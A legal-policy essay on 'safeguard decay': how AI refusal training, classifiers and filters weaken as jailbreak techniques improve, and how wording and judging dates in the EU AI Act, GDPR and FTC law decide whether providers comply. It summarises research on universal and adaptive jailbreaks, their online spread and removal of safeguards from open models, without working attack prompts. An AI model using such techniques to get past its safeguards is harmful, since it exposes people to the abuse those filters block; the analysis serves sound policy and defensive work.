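# Legal compliance when AI safeguards weaken because attacks improve

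## How a safeguard becomes inadequate without changing

An AI safeguard is a technical measure against harmful uses of an AI system or harmful output from it, such as one that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a crime. Providers, the companies that develop AI models and offer them to others, build these safeguards, and other people depend on them. For example, a legislator may require adequate protection, or a judge may decide a case on the assumption that a filter works.

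An AI safeguard can pass a thorough test in March and fail in June, even though nobody has changed it, because attackers have improved. This loss of protection is called safeguard decay. It creates a problem that lawyers already know from data security and product law. Whoever decides whether the provider complied with the rule may reach a different answer using what was known in March than using what was known in June.

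### What protects an AI model

Providers rely mainly on four kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline malicious requests. A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. Access controls determine who can use a model. Monitoring means searching usage records for signs of abuse, so that the provider can ban the user or fix the weakness that was exploited.

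All four appear in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes the release of one underlying model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Providers stack these layers because none is reliable alone. They can also repair some layers faster than others, which matters for any deadline a rule might set. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals often lag the latest attacks by months or more. A provider can retrain a separate classifier much more often.

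A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that government testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. So a law requiring an unbreakable filter would require something that no provider knows how to build.

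### How protection falls while the filter stays the same

A filter's strength depends on what attackers know how to do, so a filter can weaken even when its software stays the same. A weakness discovered in June was already there in March, and only the knowledge of it is new. What attackers know how to do changes in at least three ways.

A safeguard that stays the same can miss more attacks as new ones appear. Piet and colleagues tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In a related comparison, retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labelling, cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3%. The data are old, and the test probably favoured the detector,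 because the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about it and left out computer-generated attacks.

Attackers who target a particular defence can revise their prompt after each refusal and learn the defence's limits. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the attacker keeps learning while the defence does not change. In its experiments, two adaptive attack programs defeated both of the fixed defences tested.

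Some idea of the pace comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, who describe a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells. The company dealt with 15 new threat scenarios in two months. Its staff, working by hand, had been able to absorb three or four a month. (Some of the 15 were new kinds of harmful content and not new attacks, so the count overstates decay proper.)

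An attack also takes less work once it has been published. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Because these were different systems, the comparison does not measure how much either one's safeguards weakened over time, but it gives a sense of how much work a published attack saves.

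Jailbreaking techniques also spread. In 2023, a public website let people upload jailbreaks and vote for the ones that worked, with the most popular near the top. More recently, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. One of the four criteria in a draft scale that Anthropic has proposed for jailbreak severity is how easily a person can obtain the technique, so the same attack on the same filter gets a higher score once it is widely available online.

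Although safeguards that nobody updates can become inadequate in this way, safeguards in general have improved because providers keep replacing them. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one example. The first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but further testing revealed two broad classes of attack that still worked, so the company built a second generation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, calls this process a game of cat and mouse and reports that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high.

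### Two other changes that look like decay

If a provider puts a more capable model behind the same filter, each miss matters more because the model can help with more harmful tasks. The filter may also miss more, since a weak monitoring system can fail to interpret exchanges that the stronger model can handle. A more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to attack either. Across the models that the UK AI Security Institute compared, capability accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in resistance. The provider chose when to change the model and could have tested it with the filter first, although from outside the result looks like a safeguard decaying over time.

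Other safeguards were already poor on the day of release. The Institute found that basic, widely accessible jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that some malicious requests got an answer with no jailbreak at all. In July 2026 the testing organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and broke two of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold. The Institute traces gaps between systems mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences, so time explains little of the difference.

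In principle, a tester can tell the cases apart by varying one thing at a time. If attacks that were public at release already beat the safeguard, it was poor from the start. If those attacks fail but later ones succeed against the same model and filter, the safeguard has decayed. If the same attacks fail against the old model but succeed against a new one with the same filter, the new model caused the failure.

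In practice, it is hard to tell whether a safeguard has become inadequate or was inadequate from the start. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests several published defences with attacks built to target each one, a harder test than any of them faced when it was published, and describes the results as "not a correction of the original papers". That seems fair if the original test was honest. It is too generous if the first tester used a fixed list of old attacks when adaptive ones were already available, because the defence may have been weak from the start.

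### Where the law depends on a safeguard

Decay has different consequences depending on what a safeguard is doing in the legal argument. There are four roles worth keeping apart.

A legal duty to maintain safeguards can be a standard of conduct, which can rise as attacks improve, without new legislation. Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires organisations that handle personal data to take technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the cost and the state of the art. The state of the art is roughly the best protection generally recognised and available at the time. The leading judgment on this duty is the EU Court of Justice's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023).

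A safeguard can be a condition of permission. Several AI companies have published frameworks under which they will release a sufficiently dangerous model only with specified safeguards in place. These frameworks are voluntary, but governments can impose similar conditions. In June 2026, for example, the US government lifted export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic added a classifier against one reported jailbreak. A permission normally stands until someone withdraws it, even if the safeguard has become less effective since it was granted.

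The legal status of data can depend on a safeguard. The GDPR defines personal data as information about an "identified or identifiable" person, so data that nobody can use to identify anyone fall outside the definition. If an organisation strips the names from a set of medical records and a new technique later makes it possible to recover them, the records may become personal data again without the organisation doing anything or even noticing.

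Finally, a description of a safeguard can become part of a court ruling. Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its models. In its *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California assumed that the trained models could recite works almost word for word. It noted that software filtered the public service's inputs and outputs, and that as a result the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy reached users. The summary in the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* is worded a little more strongly: Anthropic used software "to ensure" that no infringing material got through. The order's description of the filter dates from June 2025 and will stay in the order whatever attackers learn later.

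### One filter and five dates

In a hypothetical case, a provider's filter for blocking requests for dangerous help passes an independent assessment on 1 March. On 10 June a stranger publishes an attack that gets past it, and on 14 June a researcher tells the provider. On 20 June someone uses the attack and another person is harmed. The filter's code does not change between the assessment and 5 July, when the provider ships a fix.

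Whether the provider complied depends on the rule's judging date. The safeguard must have been good enough by the knowledge and technology of that date.

| Judging date | What has just happened | Did the provider comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The filter passes its assessment | Yes |
| 10 June | A stranger publishes the attack | Yes, if only the provider's own knowledge counts; doubtful, if it has to follow public research |
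| 14 June | A researcher tells the provider | The provider knows the filter is inadequate, so the answer turns on how fast it has to act |
| 20 June | A person comes to harm | No, if the rule requires a filter that works; open, if it requires reasonable speed |
| 5 July | The fix ships | Yes from now on, which does not help the injured person |

The last three rows depend on what a reasonable speed is. The provider had six days between the warning and the harm, and it took 21 days to ship the fix. Ming and colleagues report that a fix for a new threat at Sangfor used to take between a few days and a couple of weeks, and that an automated process has cut this to between 16 and 24 hours. Six days was ample by the newer figure but might not have been enough by the older one. Sangfor's filter is small and easy to retrain, so a provider with a larger system could fairly dispute the comparison.

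The date of 14 June is also uncertain. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, and received only an automated reply. A rule has to specify whether a company "knows" what is in an inbox that nobody reads. If the clock starts only when the provider has actual knowledge, the provider has an incentive not to read its mail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability already discourages companies from reading such reports.

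The date also matters for the other kinds of reliance. If a licence was based on the 1 March assessment, it is still in force on 20 June unless someone has suspended it. A judge who wrote in April that the filter worked was correct at the time.

### Freezing and hindsight

One way a rule can go wrong is by freezing an outdated assessment. If a filter passed on 1 March, the provider would still be compliant in June and the year after, even if attacks had improved. A person injured in that time would have no claim, and the provider would have no legal reason to improve the filter before the next assessment was due. The EU Court of Justice guarded against this when it discussed evidence about security measures. It said a court may be able to do without an expert's report if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures. The review must be recent because the GDPR requires organisations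 to review their measures and update them where necessary. The judgment does not say how recent the review must be.

The opposite error is to conclude in hindsight that a safeguard must have been inadequate because harm occurred. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, so this rule would eventually find every provider in breach, including one that had done everything possible. Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook the drawbacks of a stricter filter. The new classifier Anthropic trained for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A provider can nearly always block more, but it will then block more harmless requests too.

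This problem may soon arise in American negligence suits over AI. According to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, courts will probably base the standard of reasonable care on several sources, including after-the-fact assessments of what the defendant could have done, and defendants will probably object that they are being judged in hindsight.

Hackers broke into the Bulgarian tax authority's systems, and the personal data of more than six million people ended up on the internet. One of those people claimed about 510 euros for her fear of what might happen to her data. The EU Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security measures were inappropriate, because the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it. But the court also held that the organisation holding the data must prove its measures were appropriate.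 If a court applied the same approach to the invented case, the harm on 20 June would not be enough to find against the provider. The provider would still have to prove that its protection was appropriate, which would be hard without an account of what it did in the six days after the warning.

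## Choosing the wording and the date by which a safeguard is judged

Anyone who drafts a rule about safeguards has to decide how good a safeguard must be, and on what date it must be that good. Drafters usually specify the standard but often leave out the date, so a court has to infer it. The standard and the date together determine who bears the risk of an attack that nobody had thought of when the safeguard went into use. A provider that bears this risk may be fined for something it could not have prevented, while a harmed person who bears it may have no claim against anyone.

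### Six formulas

The simplest rule names a technique, for example by requiring a classifier on every output. The provider complies as long as the classifier is running, so everyone else carries the risk of a new attack. In effect, the safeguard is judged as of the day the legislator picked the technique. Such a rule is easy to check, and a small company knows exactly what to buy. But techniques become outdated, and amending a law takes much longer than writing a jailbreak. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, quoted by Euronews (2026), said of AI law in general that legislation is much slower than innovation, so he wants rules built on principles and risk.

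A drafter can reduce the problem by letting an agency update the technique. Massachusetts's data breach law defines encrypted data partly by a 128-bit minimum, but it lets a state department redefine the term by regulation. The definition also requires a low probability that anyone could read the data without the key, so a broken 128-bit method would presumably stop counting as encryption even if the department did nothing.

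At the other extreme, a rule can require that the system not produce a certain kind of output and leave the method to the provider. The provider then carries the whole risk, and compliance is judged as of the day of the output. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the provider always has a reason to improve. However, since no provider knows how to build an unbreakable filter, the only sure way to comply is to withdraw the product. That may be acceptable for a product that society can do without, but withdrawing a general chatbot would be a great loss, and legislators who intend to ban chatbots should do so explicitly.

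"Reasonable" lies between these extremes. A provider complies if it does what a careful provider would have done, given the likely harm and the cost of preventing it. The safeguard is judged as of the date of the provider's conduct, so a later discovery counts only from the time when the provider knew or should have known of it. The person harmed therefore carries the risk of an attack that no careful provider would have expected, while the provider carries the risk of a known attack that it was slow to deal with. The GDPR and the US Federal Trade Commission treat data security in roughly this way, and the standard can rise without any amendment. However, a provider may not learn what was reasonable until a court rules, perhaps years later. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria to reduce this uncertainty, tying the required level of robustness or cybersecurity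 to how severe and how uncertain the risk is.

A "state of the art" standard compares the provider's protection with the best generally available. How demanding that is depends on the legal tradition. German law has three levels, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in its 1978 Kalkar decision on a nuclear reactor. "Generally accepted rules of technology" require only what most practitioners already do. "State of the art" requires measures at the front of technical development, even if they are not yet common practice. "State of science and technology" requires whatever precaution is necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge, and if nobody can build it yet, the authority must refuse the permit.

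A state-of-the-art rule makes the provider responsible for falling behind its competitors, but leaves the public exposed to an attack that beats the whole industry. The rule can matter a great deal because some leading models are far harder to break than others, but it is much less useful where every company's safeguards are equally weak. It also doesn't specify a date, so a drafter has to add "at release" or "at any given time", which lead to very different duties.

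"As far as technically feasible" excuses the provider from stopping attacks that no known technique can stop, so the public bears the risk of those attacks and the provider bears the risk of the rest. If the duty continues after release, the date by which the safeguard is judged moves forward as new defences become possible. The wording acknowledges that the technology is immature. Taken literally, though, it is harsher than it looks, because a stricter filter is nearly always feasible, even if it blocks more harmless requests. Drafters therefore tend to add a reference to cost. Feasibility is also hard to prove, because the provider knows most about what is feasible and has an incentive to understate it.

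The remaining term, "effective", could belong almost anywhere on this scale because it does not specify which attackers the safeguard has to stop, how often, or when. It therefore has two rows in the table below, which applies each formula to the hypothetical filter described earlier. The table assumes that the rule binds the provider continuously and that the attack was new on 10 June. "Yes" means that the provider complies.

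| Wording | 1 March: filter passes | 10 June: attack published | 14 June: provider warned | 20 June: harm | 5 July: fix ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named technique | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Effective", meaning unbroken | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | No | No | Yes, until the next attack |
| "Effective", meaning that it works in ordinary use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Reasonable" | Yes | Yes, unless a careful provider would have found the weakness | Yes, if it starts work on a fix | Depends on whether six days was long enough | Yes |
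| "State of the art" | Yes | Yes, unless protection against the attack is already generally available | Same as 10 June | No, if such protection was generally available by then | Yes, if the fix matches the best available |
| "As far as technically feasible" | Yes | Yes, if nobody knows how to stop the attack | Depends on how fast anyone could build a fix | No, if the provider could have had a fix ready | Yes |
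| Required result | Yes | No, if the stranger's test produced a harmful output | No further breach without a new harmful output | No | Yes, until the next attack |

Suppose the drafter sets the judging date at release, and the release was on 1 March. Every row is then "yes" throughout. If the rule applies only on the day of release, a later attack doesn't affect compliance, whether the wording is "reasonable" or "state of the art".

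### What happened to "effective" in copyright law

Copyright lawyers had to decide what "effective" means once somebody has broken the safeguard. Film studios sold DVDs with an encryption system called CSS. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, released a program that decrypted them, and copies of it spread online. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits supplying tools for getting round a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine that had posted the program. The publisher argued, among other things, that CSS used weak encryption and so did not control access effectively.

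In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York rejected this reading. Under the Act's definition, a measure counts if, in its ordinary operation, people need information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to get at the work, regardless of how strong the encryption is. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, added that the defendants' reading would limit the law's protection to measures that nobody could break, which do not need it.

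A Finnish court applied a different definition. The EU's 2001 copyright directive treats a measure as effective if it "achieves the protection objective". In 2007 the Helsinki District Court acquitted two Finns who had published ways of getting round CSS. It reasoned that tools for defeating CSS had been freely available online for years, so CSS no longer achieved its objective. The Helsinki Court of Appeal later reversed the decision.

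The Finnish district court took safeguard decay seriously in its acquittal. It judged CSS by what ordinary people could do at the time of the case, and by then a measure that had once kept most of them out stopped hardly anyone. But if a measure loses its legal protection once enough people can defeat it, people can make circumvention lawful by doing it on a large scale. The New York court avoided this result with a test that does not depend on the date, so a measure that qualifies in its first year still qualifies after everyone has the tool to defeat it.

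Copyright law can set such a low bar because "effective" there determines whether the law protects the owner of a safeguard against people who break it. In AI law, the word is usually part of a duty that the owner owes to other people. If a safety rule adopted Judge Kaplan's reading, a provider could comply by installing any filter that worked in ordinary use, even if many people knew how to get past it, and the rule would do little to protect the people to whom the duty is owed.

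The opposite reading, that "effective" means "unbroken", also fails in safety law because it eventually puts every provider in breach. A company has less reason to spend on safeguards if it will be in breach anyway. It also has a reason to discourage testing, since a system that nobody has examined remains "effective" for longer. A drafter who wants to keep the word therefore has to specify whom the safeguard must be effective against, the date by which an attack must have been known to count, and the failure rate allowed.

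### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate images

Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced huge numbers of sexualised deepfakes, some of them of children (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Regulators opened investigations under existing law almost at once, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Tech Policy Press). EU legislators then added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) contains the wording of the ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

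The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who negotiated it, called it an "outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, which is a fair description for apps whose purpose is to make such images. For other systems, including general image generators and chatbots, Article 5(1a) adds conditions, without which the ban would be a required result. Their providers break the law only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

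Legislators explained these conditions in recital 12 of the amending regulation. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but do not let them override the text.)

The safeguards have to be "reasonable and adequate", which recital 12 treats as separate tests. Measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The ban therefore combines three of the formulas above: "reasonable", "state of the art" and a softened form of the required result. A provider that copies the best filter on the market has not done enough if that filter demonstrably lets too much through. The recital gives examples of safeguards, including refusal training, content filters and abuse detection,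 but does not require any particular one, so the law is not tied to a technique that will become outdated.

"Reliably prevent" is harder to interpret. In ordinary language, a safeguard that every competent tester has bypassed is not reliable. The recital's "sufficiently reduce" is milder, and it is the only reading that a provider could satisfy. Köver mentions that OpenAI and Google already block requests to depict a person naked, and that people can get round these blocks. If "reliably" meant "always", a general image generator could hardly remain on the EU market, and nothing in the recitals suggests that legislators intended this. They stated that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. However, "reliably prevent" is the wording of the article itself, and an authority that wants to be strict will quote it.

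The judgment of reliability has to take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises this older term of the AI Act because its definition relies on a system's intended purpose without explaining who determines that purpose. The objection seems overstated, since the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends. But the definition does leave open how specific the foresight has to be. A provider can foresee that somebody will find a jailbreak for any given model, but not the details of a new one. A provider charged over the events of 20 June will therefore argue that it could not have foreseen the particular attack, while the authority will argue that jailbreaks in general were foreseeable.

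A workable answer would be to ask whether the attack was of a known kind. A careful provider could have tested for the stranger's method in March if it was a variation on a known type, but not if it was a new type. Recital 12 gives some support to the wider view, because it includes reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the safeguards in what the provider must consider. Euronews also gives some support, because it describes the duty as stopping users who get past filters "with clever prompts or minor image alterations", which are broad classes of behaviour. Neither passage helps much with an attack that belongs to no known class.

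The words "without requiring significant technical modification" distinguish using a system through its normal controls from altering the system itself. A jailbreak does not alter the system, so the provider has to deal with it. Köver explains that if somebody removes the safeguards from an openly published model, the result counts as a new system and that person is liable for it. Plenty of tools can be misused without any modification or attack, so their misuse is not a case of safeguards decaying. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog found in July 2026 that seven of the nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

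Even this condition can change over time. Removing a model's safeguards may take an expert a week in March, but by June somebody may have published a program that does it in one step. Whether the modification is still "significant" depends on whether the word refers to the change in the model, which is the same, or to the effort of making it, which is now much smaller, and the text supports either reading.

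Finally, the system must have safeguards to "correct observed or reported misuse". This is the part of the ban that deals most directly with decay. Recital 12 extends it to cases in which someone has circumvented the safeguards, and requires corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and for the way the provider released it, including open-source releases. Neither the ban nor the recital sets a deadline. The word "reported" helps with one problem from the five-date case, the warning sent to an inbox nobody reads, because misuse is reported when somebody reports it, whether or not the provider opens the message. The recital also covers reported circumvention, which includes a researcher's demonstration even if the provider objects that the demonstration is not misuse.

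Before the ban was adopted, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that a provider with appropriate security and corrective measures should not be liable for a jailbreak, as long as its system does not explicitly facilitate such images. Legislators instead chose a similar but less protective rule, under which a jailbreak does not prove a breach but does oblige the provider to respond. This seems the better choice for safeguards that weaken over time, because an exemption would have taken effect at the moment of the jailbreak, when the provider most needs a reason to act.

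### Does the ban reach a safeguard that fails later?

The ban's weak point is its wording. It prohibits "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and the AI Act defines placing on the market as the *first* making available of a system in the EU. Read literally, this means safeguards are judged as of the day of release. A provider that released a system with adequate safeguards on 1 March did nothing unlawful that day, and it has not placed the system on the market again since.

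The separate ban on using such systems does not fill the gap, because it applies only to deployers who set out to make the prohibited material. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for purely personal use. The ban therefore does not cover a private individual who makes such an image at home, although criminal law may apply to them. This makes the provider's safeguard, and the date on which it has to work, very important.

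There is a good argument that the duty continues after release. There is no misuse to correct until people use a system, so the wording about correction would have little effect if only the day of release counted. The European Parliament and Council also wrote in recital 12 that providers should take corrective measures when someone observes or reports circumvention, and that a provider that keeps control of its system, for instance through a website, could follow up cases of misuse. According to Köver, companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems. Giving them time to adapt products already on sale makes sense only if the ban covers those products.

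A provider's lawyer could reply that Article 5(1a) requires the system to *have* safeguards to prevent and safeguards to correct. A provider can have a correction procedure on the day of release, such as a reporting address and staff who can retrain the filter. On this reading, a system with such a procedure was lawful when it went on the market, and a slow response in June is poor service but not a prohibited practice. The size of the fine strengthens this argument, since courts are reluctant to interpret unclear wording broadly when the penalty can reach 7% of turnover.

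The continuing reading seems more likely to prevail, at least for services that the provider runs itself. Under the literal reading, a company could know its filter had failed, do nothing, and still not violate a ban whose text mentions correction. Even the literal reading would leave some protection, though. If a provider had a reporting address in March but ignored everything sent to it, an authority could argue that it never had a real procedure. Each new system a provider releases is also a new placing on the market, so a provider that often replaces its products faces a new judging date with each release.

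On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies. Comments are open until 8 January 2027, so a provider or a victims' group can still ask for an answer about later attacks. The final version will probably have the same status as the Commission's earlier guidance on prohibited practices. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes that earlier guidance as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation reserved for the EU Court of Justice. The legislators could have avoided the question of later attacks by prohibiting "placing on the market or continuing to make available".

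### Two other dates in the same Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects "throughout their lifecycle". They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output by exploiting weaknesses. "Appropriate" is about as flexible as "reasonable", so a successful attack does not by itself prove a breach. But a provider cannot defend itself by saying that the system was robust when it was sold. In the five-date case, the question under Article 15 would be whether the protection was still appropriate on 20 June.

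None of this applies yet. Standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. (A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, which brings in the separate problem of certificates that age.)

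The transitional rule conflicts with the idea of a lifecycle because it exempts unchanged systems, whose safeguards are the most exposed to decay. Under recital 39, if a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change. A significant design change makes all the requirements apply. If a company first sells recruitment software in November 2027 and never changes it, Article 15 will still not apply in 2030, even if the software's protection against attacks is ineffective by then. A competitor that rebuilds its system to resist the new attacks may lose the exemption. A routine security patch is probably not a significant design change, but a new set of safeguards might be, so a cautious lawyer could advise keeping the old ones.

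Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) records that the duty began on 2 August 2026. Since 2 December, it has also covered systems that were already on the market when the duty began. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which technical standards may reflect.

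The four adjectives set a demanding standard, but the second half of the sentence makes it much weaker. If someone discovers a way to strip marks from images and nobody knows how to prevent it, the provider is not in breach. The words "generally acknowledged" lower the standard further, towards what German lawyers call accepted rules of technology. Providers don't have to adopt a new defence until it is generally recognised, while an attack can work without being recognised. However, limiting the duty in this way seems realistic for a technology that is still developing, and the maximum fine, €15 million or 3% of turnover, is less than half the maximum for breaching the ban on intimate images.

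Because the duty concerns outputs, it applies anew each time the system generates something. A provider that used the best marking available in March cannot rely on it for an image generated in September if a better method has since become generally acknowledged and affordable. This does not depend on what "placing on the market" means. Improving the system in September does not change the images from March, which are already in circulation with the old mark.

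## Applying the duty of reasonable security as attacks improve

Of these formulas, "reasonable" has one of the longest records of enforcement in data security. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has used it against companies with weak data security since the early 2000s, under a 1914 statute that does not mention data. Most of the cases concern stolen customer records, but the FTC and the courts had to work out how much a careful company has to do when attackers have learned something since it built its defences. AI providers now face the same question.

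### When weak security is unfair

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, covering both how a company behaves and what it leads people to believe. Under section 5(n), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

A practice can become unfair under this test without changing. Suppose a company protects its customers' accounts with a login that only a few specialists can defeat. Injury is unlikely, and the customers benefit from a cheap and convenient service. Then somebody publishes a tool that lets anyone in. Injury is now likely, the customers still have no way to inspect the company's systems, and the convenience no longer outweighs the danger. Section 5(n) sets no date for judging a practice, but whether it is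 "likely to cause" injury depends on what attackers can do at the time.

### Fair notice, and orders that a court can enforce

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected companies' objection that this standard is too vague to obey. Hackers had broken into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen customers' card details. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The judges held that a company has a right to know that the law might cover its conduct, and that section 5(n) gives enough notice because it requires companies to weigh the probable harm to consumers against the cost of better security. They accepted that some cases would be borderline but did not consider Wyndham's one of them, since the FTC alleged that parts of its network had no firewall.

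The Wyndham judges also wrote that, at least after the second break-in, the company should have realised that a court could find its security inadequate. A provider that has received a working jailbreak is in a similar position, even if it could have argued beforehand that it was hard to say whether its filter was adequate.

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had more success with a narrower objection, to the vagueness of the FTC's order. Somebody had installed a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, and exposed a file with the details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) traced the FTC's standard to the ordinary law of negligence and assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had fallen short of it. His court, the appeals court in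 Atlanta, still struck down the order because it did not tell LabMD what to do.

Tjoflat imagined a later dispute in which the FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs some additional measure, and the company's expert disagrees. The order never mentions the measure, so a judge has no basis for punishing the company for omitting it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018) adds that the FTC would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, which is hard when the standard is only reasonableness.

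This is a problem for safeguards that weaken over time, because a new attack can require a measure that the order doesn't list. A court can enforce an order that lists specific measures, but the list becomes outdated, while an order that requires only reasonable protection still applies as attacks change but may be unenforceable. The ruling limits only how the FTC can write its orders, so the agency can still bring a new case against a company whose security has become unreasonable. The ruling binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge an FTC order wherever it does business, so most national companies could bring their challenge there.

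The FTC responded by rewriting its orders. PubKGroup's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes* lists more specific requirements, stricter accountability for outside assessors, and duties for boards and senior managers. *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (Wright and Hamin 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, compares orders from before and after the ruling. Of the 14 later orders it examines, 12 require penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in, and six require multifactor authentication, a login that needs something besides a password. The FTC still kept the general duty to identify foreseeable risks and design safeguards against them. That duty could face LabMD's objection again, but companies that settle usually give up the right to challenge the order.

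### What a careful company would have known

The study covers 47 cases from 2002 to 2024, all brought under section 5 alone. In 44 of them, the FTC alleged that a company's security was not reasonable. Wright and Hamin find that the agency repeatedly uses a few kinds of evidence.

The FTC has used several kinds of evidence to argue that a company should have protected against an attack. It told the clothing company Guess that security experts had been warning about attacks like the one it suffered since at least 1997, and that the industry had been receiving reports of successful ones since 2000. In other complaints, it described a weakness as commonly known among IT professionals. The FTC also considers the cost of a fix. The camera maker TRENDnet had failed to protect stored login details, although free software for the purpose had been available since 2008. In some cases the FTC cites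 its own earlier complaints, as it did in 2022 when it argued that the alcohol delivery company Drizly should have learned from a 2018 case against Uber.

All of this evidence comes from a particular time, so the standard changes as newer evidence appears. Between 2008 and 2011, the FTC faulted four companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. Research then suggested that forced changes did little for security, the agency said so publicly in 2016, and the study finds no later complaint that makes that criticism. By contrast, the study counts three complaints that treat the absence of multifactor authentication as unreasonable, all from 2022 or later. The shift toward expecting it may have been more gradual than the count suggests, because the FTC had already mentioned two-factor login as an example in its 2013 complaint against LabMD.

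Two examples come close to true safeguard decay. The education company Chegg protected stored passwords with a scrambling method that the FTC called outdated and insecure. Such a method stays the same while attackers' computers and techniques improve. Similarly, codes sent by text message were once a clear improvement on a password alone, but attackers learned to trick people into handing them over. An FTC staff post recommends replacing numeric codes with logins that resist these tricks, such as physical security keys. A company that introduced text-message codes and then stopped keeping up with new attacks could therefore have exceeded the standard at first and fallen short of it a few years later.

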